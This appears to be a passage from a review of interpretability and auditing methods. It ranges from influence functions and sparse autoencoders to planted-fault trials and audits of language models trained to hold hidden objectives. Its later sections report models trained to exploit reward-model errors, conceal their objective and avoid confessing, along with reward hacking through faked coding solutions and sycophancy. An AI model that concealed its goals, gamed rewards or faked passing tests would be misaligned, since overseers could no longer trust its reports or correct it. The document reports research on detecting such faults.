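Attribution may show that a model relies on a tag without showing which training photographs caused this. The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, an old statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate that effect without retraining.

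Training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the slopes of the individual losses cancel out. Removing example z upsets the balance slightly, and the weights move to a new minimum. How far they move depends on the slope of the loss on z, written ∇ℓ(z), and on the curvature of the average loss, which is a matrix H of second derivatives:

change in θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

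Multiplying this by the slope of the loss on a test case t gives the estimated change in the test loss:

change in ℓ(t) ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

If the result is positive, removing z would increase the error on t, so z was helpful. If it is negative, z was harmful, and the auditor can check whether its label is wrong.

A simple model shows how accurate the approximation can be. Suppose a clinic predicts that every patient will wait 10 minutes, the average of 100 recorded times. One record says 60 minutes. With the loss ½(y − θ)², where y is a recorded time and θ is the prediction, the curvature is 1 and the slope on that record is 10 − 60 = −50. The formula gives a change in the average of −50/100 = −0.5 minutes when the record is removed. The true change is −0.505 minutes.

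For a neural network, the curvature matrix H is the main computational burden. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries, or about four terabytes, and inverting the matrix directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoid storing the matrix by using an iterative method that computes H⁻¹∇ℓ(t) from products of H with single vectors. Each product takes little more computation than an ordinary training calculation. The auditor then needs the slope of the loss on every training example, which still takes a great deal of computation when the model is a language model.

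The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum with well-behaved curvature, which is often not true of neural networks. An influence score is therefore a prediction about retraining, and the auditor can check it by removing the highest-ranked examples and training again. Ranking examples one by one may also help little if the fault comes from many of them. The X-ray model learned to use the marker from thousands of films, so removing any single film would hardly change the model.

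### Reading and copying activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To find out whether a network represents chest drains, an auditor collects its activations h on films with and without drains, and fits

p(drain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If the probe recognises drains on new films, the activations contain information about drains. The network may still ignore that information when diagnosing the patient, so the finding is only a correlation. The auditor also had to think of drains before she could collect the films.

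A sparse autoencoder does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version,

s = ReLU(A·h + a) and ĥ = B·s + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list s holds the strengths of the dictionary features, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ sᵢ

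The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, while the second penalises active features, which keeps most of them at zero. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site at the AI company Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a small, one-layer language model. If a feature for chest drains were active on many of the films that an X-ray network labelled as collapsed lungs, the auditor would have a possible cause to investigate. But the network might represent the drain simply because it is in the film, without using it to choose the label.

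Activation patching tests whether a particular set of activations affects the output. Suppose that a deep network gives log-odds of 1.5 for a film with the marker, and −2.5 for the same film with the marker painted out. The auditor runs the first film and saves the activations at one place in one layer. She then runs the second film, but replaces the activations at that place with the saved ones. If the log-odds rise to 1.1, the share of the marker's effect that she has restored is

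[1.1 − (−2.5)] / [1.5 − (−2.5)] = 3.6 / 4 = 90%

Everything else about the run was the same, so the copied activations caused the change. As a control, copying activations from elsewhere in the layer should have much less effect. The result shows where in the network the marker has its influence, but not why training produced that influence. A patch that has no effect is weaker evidence, because the network may carry the same information along another route. Patching also requires two suitable inputs, so the auditor must already suspect the marker or search through many pairs.

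### Descriptions of activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of sparse autoencoders are still complex. Newer tools use language models to translate activations into ordinary sentences. One kind, the activation oracle, accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. At an early layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

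h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, wherever v comes from. The researchers then fine-tune the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a chatbot received. In others, it makes a yes-or-no judgement about a text, and in the rest it predicts the words before or after the activations. The researchers hope the oracle will then also answer questions whose answers nobody knows.

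Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and that training did not teach them to express uncertainty. An oracle might also work out the original text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes the tools hard to evaluate, since an auditor who already has the text would learn nothing new. To address this problem, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues taught several models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, then took activations from a prompt that contained only a name. On three open models, oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a copy without the training. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Because the prompt did not contain the answers, the oracles must have read more than the text from the activations, but their answers were too inaccurate for an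 auditor to rely on.

A natural-language autoencoder writes a description without receiving a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from that text alone. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions and training rewards those that give the smallest error:

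error = ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

This formula does not require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the team first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This kept the descriptions readable but, as the researchers acknowledge, introduced unknown biases. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

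One of their cases leads from an odd output back to the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply early and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

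The descriptions led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the data and found matching examples, which independently supported the guess. Retraining without those examples would directly test whether they caused the fault.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of an activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and made related changes. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, then steered the model by adding the difference between the outputs to its activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and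 "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edit may merely have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. Because the edit did not mention any particular answer, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt,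 and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. Some descriptions contain made-up quotations or name a book that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more often correct than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking the conclusions by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's rigged answer of 492 and reported the correct one, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The team then drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual dictionary features contributed to an output, and it pointed to the same explanation.

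A verbaliser can also infer things that the activation does not contain, because it is a capable language model. A linear probe is less able to do this. A sparse autoencoder, however, can identify only the features in its dictionary, which may lack an important concept.

A description that reconstructs an activation well may still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users of these tools nevertheless judge descriptions mainly by reconstruction.

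*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the gap on one released system, using the system's own reconstructor to score how well descriptions fitted an activation. The verbaliser's description scored better than a description of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then altered one claim in the description to contradict the conversation. The original scored better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases, that is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The experiment is small, and it treats the verbaliser's own text as true. But the reconstructor had the real activation for comparison, which a human reader would not, and every altered claim could be checked against the conversation. Claims about a model's intentions would be harder to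 check.

Researchers have begun to change the training for this reason. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to model the whole range of activations compatible with a description, instead of a single best guess. On three families of models, this curbed the growth of invented claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

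*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) kept the usual reconstruction target but added a language model that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. A short final phase of this training made the claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing also found that all their measures of usefulness improved early in training. Later, the descriptions became worse at revealing a text's historical period and the methods behind answers to mathematical problems, even as reconstruction kept improving.

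In one of their tests, a judge tried to infer from the description of a single activation whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers had checked this by removing the hint and rerunning the model, Qwen3-8B. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements made the descriptions much more useful for this task. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better translation of the activations would not help, and the auditor would still have to edit the prompt and rerun the model.

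## Do the methods reveal faults that were planted on purpose?

If a heatmap highlights the ink around a mole, the auditor can edit the image to test whether the model relies on the ink. But if the heatmaps show nothing odd, she can't tell whether the model is sound or the method missed a fault. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a model trained on ordinary data, so we can't work out what share of them a method finds. Researchers therefore plant a fault, for example by printing a tag on every training image of one class, and check whether a method, or a person using it, finds the tag.

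A good trial also includes a model with no planted fault, because otherwise an investigator could catch every fault by calling every model faulty. To measure how much the tool helps, the trial needs a second group of people who work without it.

### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described one of the best-known trials with a planted fault. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. On another 60 pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf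 without snow. Afterwards the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

That is a large change, but the same students answered both times, and there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students may have noticed the snow on the second look even without the explanations. All of them judged a bad model, so the trial can't show whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one.

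The same paper tested people on a fault that nobody had planted. In a public collection of newsgroup posts, headers and author names reveal whether a post comes from a group about Christianity or one about atheism. A classifier trained on these posts scored 94.0% on held-out posts, while a second one, trained after the researchers had removed many of the giveaway words, scored 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the second classifier did better, scoring 69.0% against 57.3% for the first.

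Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked crowd workers, 100 for each version of the test, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers saw explanations for only six documents, yet they were good at picking the second classifier. They did best with LIME and documents chosen to cover many different words. The researchers contrast this with the study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many mistakes on newsgroup posts without noticing the problem.

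### Explaining a network with random weights

A convincing explanation may have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drawing a new heatmap after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that describes the learned rule should change. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

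Gradient maps, which show how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, changed substantially in both checks. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, barely changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model.

A third method multiplies each pixel by its gradient:

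attribution of pixel i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a picture of a white digit on a black background, xᵢ is zero for every background pixel, so those pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are. Only the strokes of the digit can have nonzero attributions, so the digit remains visible in the heatmap even if the network is random. Random weights scramble the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, although the heatmaps still looked alike.

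The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't prove that a heatmap is right. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of a network had random weights, though a modified version removed much of the outline. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the copyright tag on horse pictures. Their conclusion still holds because they also erased the tag and pasted it onto a car. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and its heatmaps changed a great deal.

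### Four bugs and 54 testers

Random weights are only one way for a model to go wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug and compared attribution methods on each. For the first, they pasted all the birds in a training set onto skies and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified these backgrounds without animals at 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

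They also ran a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Planted bug | Attribution heatmaps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Background gives away the class | Highlighted the background | Had doubts but did not clearly reject the model |
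| 10% of training labels wrong | Looked alike with the right and the wrong label | Rejected the model, mainly because of its predictions |
| Trained weights replaced by random ones | Barely changed with some methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Often looked normal, though the ranking of pixels differed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

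With the three attribution methods in the study, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels. Most testers of the model that relied on backgrounds said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

The testers therefore noticed the odd heatmaps but gave more weight to a wrong breed name. Relying on wrong answers is a problem for auditing, because a shortcut that works on the collected data produces few of them. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they know dogs, and might behave differently on a task where they cannot judge the answers.

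### Signals that nobody mentions

In these trials the researchers knew what a correct heatmap should highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens if the investigator doesn't know which signal to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis in knees and to recognise breeds of dog. One class in each training set carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model f had learned the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes:

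spurious score = P( f(x with the signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here j is the class that carried the signal in training. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if that score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The researchers then compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the signal, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. An investigator who suspected the tag could therefore have confirmed it, but no method reliably revealed the blur.

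The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for models that didn't rely on it. On dog pictures with the tag, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on it and 0.76 for the model that ignored it. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test with random weights, highlighted the tag best on hand X-rays, scoring 0.81, but it also scored 0.61 there for the sound model. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector will probably highlight it for any model.

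Another method, TCAV, measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the investigator defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results showed no sign of a fault.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings, including those of people who saw only the predictions. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture.

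| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed people to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV did so for informed people. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the tools. Uninformed people with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, while those without explanations gave both a 4. But a 3 means that the typical participant was undecided about a model that should not have been deployed.

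*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to this result. It proposes a different way to score how well explanations detect unknown signals, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Both could be right, because the heatmaps of a faulty and a sound model may differ in a way that a calculation can detect, while a person with only one of the models has nothing to compare it with.

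Evidence from text is similarly mixed. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found that an attribution method's success depended on the task and the type of shortcut.

### Triggers in image networks

A planted fault can also be a trigger, a rare feature that makes the model give one particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier with 1,000 possible answers. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog", four were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of validation pictures, and the objects on 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on clean pictures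 fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods an easy task, which was to locate a patch in a picture. Most struggled to do this better than an edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion is a black-box method that covers one part of the picture at a time and measures how the output changes, so it needs no access to the network's weights.

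The second task was harder, because the methods had no pictures with the trigger. Feature synthesis methods build a picture or patch from scratch that pushes the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues showed the results of nine such methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5% correct answers, and even the best single methods stayed below 50% on average. If a share s of people recognise the trigger and the others guess, a result of 50% would mean

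s + (1 − s)/8 = 0.5, so s ≈ 0.43

Even with the best single method, fewer than 43% of people on average recognised the trigger. None of the methods worked for the styles.

Finding a trigger in practice would be harder still. The researchers set the methods to target a known wrong answer, and the participants had a list of options. An auditor who did not know which wrong answer to target would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 possible answers and then describe what she saw in her own words.

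One of the methods found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of photographs for pieces that change the network's answer when pasted into another picture. The network mistook envelopes for cartons when a cat was pasted in, and tandem bicycles for tricycles when a young child was pasted in. Casper and colleagues attribute these mistakes to biases in the training photographs. The method worked less well between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one of 1,000 pasted pieces worked on at least half the pictures.

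This method starts from adversarial attacks, which search for changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer. Attacks also did well in a contest between two teams described in *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*. One team trained two similar image networks, one of them on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, so that both performed almost equally well on harmless data. The other team had to identify the compromised network. With hints from the first team, attack-based tests identified it every time, while integrated gradients (an attribution method), adding noise and directly comparing the two models gave more varied results. A planted behaviour may be easy to attack because the network has learned a strong link between a feature and an answer. The task was also easier than an ordinary audit because the second team knew that exactly one network was faulty.

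### Developers at work

Most of these trials asked people for a rating or a choice, but a developer has to work out what is wrong. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 machine learning practitioners try this in one-hour sessions. The participants took over a classifier for ten species of bird from a fictional intern. The researchers had chosen its training pictures so that it would learn bad rules. For example, every picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did.

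Participants could look at heatmaps, lists of features described in words, and the model's accuracy for each species. They could also ask, for example, how often the model used a cactus. They identified 3.5 bugs on average, where a bug counted fully only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction. About two thirds of participants succeeded at the task. However, the researchers raised four specific failures with each participant during the session, so the average doesn't measure unaided discovery. The study also had no group that worked without explanations.

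Participants usually began with species that the model often got wrong. They rarely considered that a correct answer might depend on a bad feature unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such cases by accident, when heatmaps of correctly classified birds highlighted the background. Others noticed words such as "water" or "branch" in the list of features the model used most. One participant decided after a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour, then looked only for confirmation and missed the other bugs. Some also assumed that any feature behind a correct answer must be good.

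*DeepSeer* (2023) describes a tool for recurrent networks, an older kind of language network that processes text word by word. The tool groups the network's internal values into a small number of states and draws the path between them as the network processes a text. In one example, the network labelled a clearly negative comment as positive. The path showed that the prediction switched to positive at the word "quarters" and stayed there. Of the 28 training sentences containing that word, 27 were labelled positive.

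The researchers compared DeepSeer with LIME in a study of 28 students. In a talk published by Never Work in Theory, one of the developers reports that students using DeepSeer explained the causes of errors more reasonably and found more of the words that led to them. This suggests that following a network's internal steps can reveal more than attribution alone, at least on small networks. However, the students were explaining mistakes that somebody had already found, and nobody in the comparison worked without a tool.

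Even a model that people can read in full may be hard to debug. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could see the coefficients of a linear model of house prices but still struggled to spot its mistakes.

### Confirming and discovering

On the whole, people and methods did better when they had information about what to look for. TCAV detected the tag only when somebody supplied it as a concept, the attack-based tests had hints, and the people briefly trained to identify birds needed prompting to question correct answers. But some positive results came without this help. Nobody told the students about the snow or the crowd workers about the newsgroup headers, and the envelopes that turned into cartons surprised even the researchers.

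Whether the signal is in the inputs that the investigator examines seems to matter as much as whether she suspects it. In the heatmap comparisons by Adebayo and colleagues, an "unknown" signal meant that the investigator had only pictures without it. That is a strict condition. If a shortcut has raised a cross-validation score, it must also be present in the held-out data, so an auditor with the developer's data can look at examples of it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag, it was on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Someone who looks at ten random horse heatmaps will see at least one tagged picture with probability

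1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Casper and colleagues planted each patch in one in every 3,000 training pictures. Someone who looks at 100 training pictures has about a 3% chance of seeing a particular patch. Attribution is therefore much better suited to finding common shortcuts than rare triggers. To find rare triggers, an auditor needs a method that searches beyond the collected data.

She must also recognise that the signal is irrelevant. Anyone can tell that snow is not part of a wolf and that an author's name is not an argument about religion. A blurred background is harder to notice, and a layperson may not know which parts of a hand X-ray indicate age.

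An auditor can confirm a suspicion with a black-box test such as the spurious score, so an explanation is most valuable for raising the suspicion in the first place. The evidence is weakest for this use, and much of it comes from studies that were small or had no control group.

### How natural is a planted fault?

Planted faults tend to be stronger than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal changed its answer more than 85% of the time. By comparison, the pneumothorax model that did worse on cases without a chest drain still had an AUC of 0.77 on them, so it had also learned something about the disease. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger usually creates a strong link to the answer, and that finding one may therefore be much easier than debugging a real model. The ordinary objects they used as triggers, which worked less than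 half the time, are probably the closest to natural faults.

Researchers also choose faults they can describe. A tag, a patch or a cactus has a name and a clear outline, which suits heatmaps and multiple-choice questions. A model might instead rely on a faint noise pattern from one camera, and the failures with the blurred background suggest that current heatmaps would not reveal it.

These two differences make the trials easier than real audits, but others make them harder. A trigger is rare by design, while a natural shortcut may appear in thousands of films. Most participants also had an hour or less and no special knowledge of the subject. A radiologist who works with a model for months might notice things they missed.

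A network with a planted fault still has its natural ones, which complicates scoring. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on the same photographs will learn to associate forks with food. If an investigator reports a natural fault like this instead of the planted one, her answer counts as wrong.

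## Does looking inside help to audit language models?

A request for an omelette recipe has thousands of acceptable answers and no answer key. If a chatbot's recipe includes chocolate, that is probably a mistake, but a benchmark of exam questions won't reveal it.

The fault may also be a tendency that no single answer reveals, because each answer may be defensible by itself. Suppose a model's answers on foreign policy favour Russia 60% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. An auditor would need about 390 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. She would also have to suspect a bias towards Russia to know what to count.

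An accuracy figure covers only the questions that someone wrote down with answers. Searching a model's activations for other faults looks promising, because they might contain a suspicious concept even when the outputs look normal. Researchers have tested this idea in several trials since 2025, and the results seem to conflict.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring any recipe highly if it contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model also exploited the other five. The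 52 behaviours have only one thing in common, the claim that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. After some open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours that shared it. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data all gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed.

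The successful teams' breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the errors. Several methods led them to these documents. Some auditors catalogued the model's odd answers or asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others wrote the start of a fake private note for the model to continue, and it sometimes added a reminder not to mention reward models.

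The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the dictionary features that became active. This led the team to the documents about reward models within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's researchers first thought that the tool had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. Then they entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and the search found the documents just as well. The 90-minute success is therefore weak evidence for looking inside the model, because an auditor with the training data could have used semantic search instead.

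The autoencoder did better in a second comparison. When the researchers used a recipe for a chocolate omelette to search the data, they found only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, which the innocent-looking text did not mention. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

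With only four teams, the trial can't separate the effects of data, tools and skill. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and says the work does not settle whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice. It also points out that a real fault may not trace back to a small set of documents.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

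Human teams can't repeat a trial once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an agent that runs on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, while others criticised AI regulation when specific laws came up.

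The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked. In an earlier summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put the rate at about 51% of test prompts for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on demonstrations. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method, SFT, used only examples of evasive answers and of the planted behaviour, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions. Over 14 behaviours, the two ways of planting and two ways of concealing produced 56 models.

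In all 13 settings the agent could chat with the model, and in 12 it also had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous because wrong guesses aren't penalised. The researchers ran each setting 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

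The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model. The three best tools were all black-box. Text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Making the model write the user's messages raised it to 53.2%, and writing the first words of the model's answers raised it to 51.6%. With each of these tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. When the agent used the same three techniques without the helper, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone, so the gain came from the helper's many prompts rather than the kind of access.

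Five tools used the models' activations. The table shows how they did on average, by type of model.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat | Success with the best black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | 86.6% with text completion |
| Demonstrations | SFT | Almost unchanged, at about 34% | Modest gains |
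| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% with text completion |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points lower | No tool gained more than 2.1 points |

The tools behind these averages performed very differently. One of the five, honesty steering, pushes the model's activations in a direction derived from honest and dishonest answers. In the first row of the table it did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. The strongest white-box tools were activation oracles and a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

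Sparse autoencoders did help with one model, which had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed in the model's answers. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

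Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model wrote them as Anthropic employees. The agent then posed as an Anthropic employee and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations.

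These comparisons don't isolate the value of seeing activations. The autoencoder and the oracle reported on 50 fixed, general prompts, while the helper could aim its prompts at whatever the agent suspected. A behaviour that depends on the user's employer may leave little trace on general prompts. The test also suits text completion, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour can reproduce something like them when given raw text. A model that picked up a fault in ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce.

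### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

A tool's output can contain the answer without helping the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". One of their models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to programming contests' input and output formats. Agents that saw these features asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for faked solutions.

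The agent often hardly used its tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent from methods that worked. Honesty steering often produced confessions to misconduct that the models did not show, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent could also read reports from Petri, a program in which one language model holds test conversations with another. With the reports, it found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chatting. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 by chatting. Agents that read the reports questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation.

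Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. But in *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with current models and found that stronger auditors are also sensitive to what they read beforehand. They examined reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on coding tasks that have no proper solution. Judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 10.

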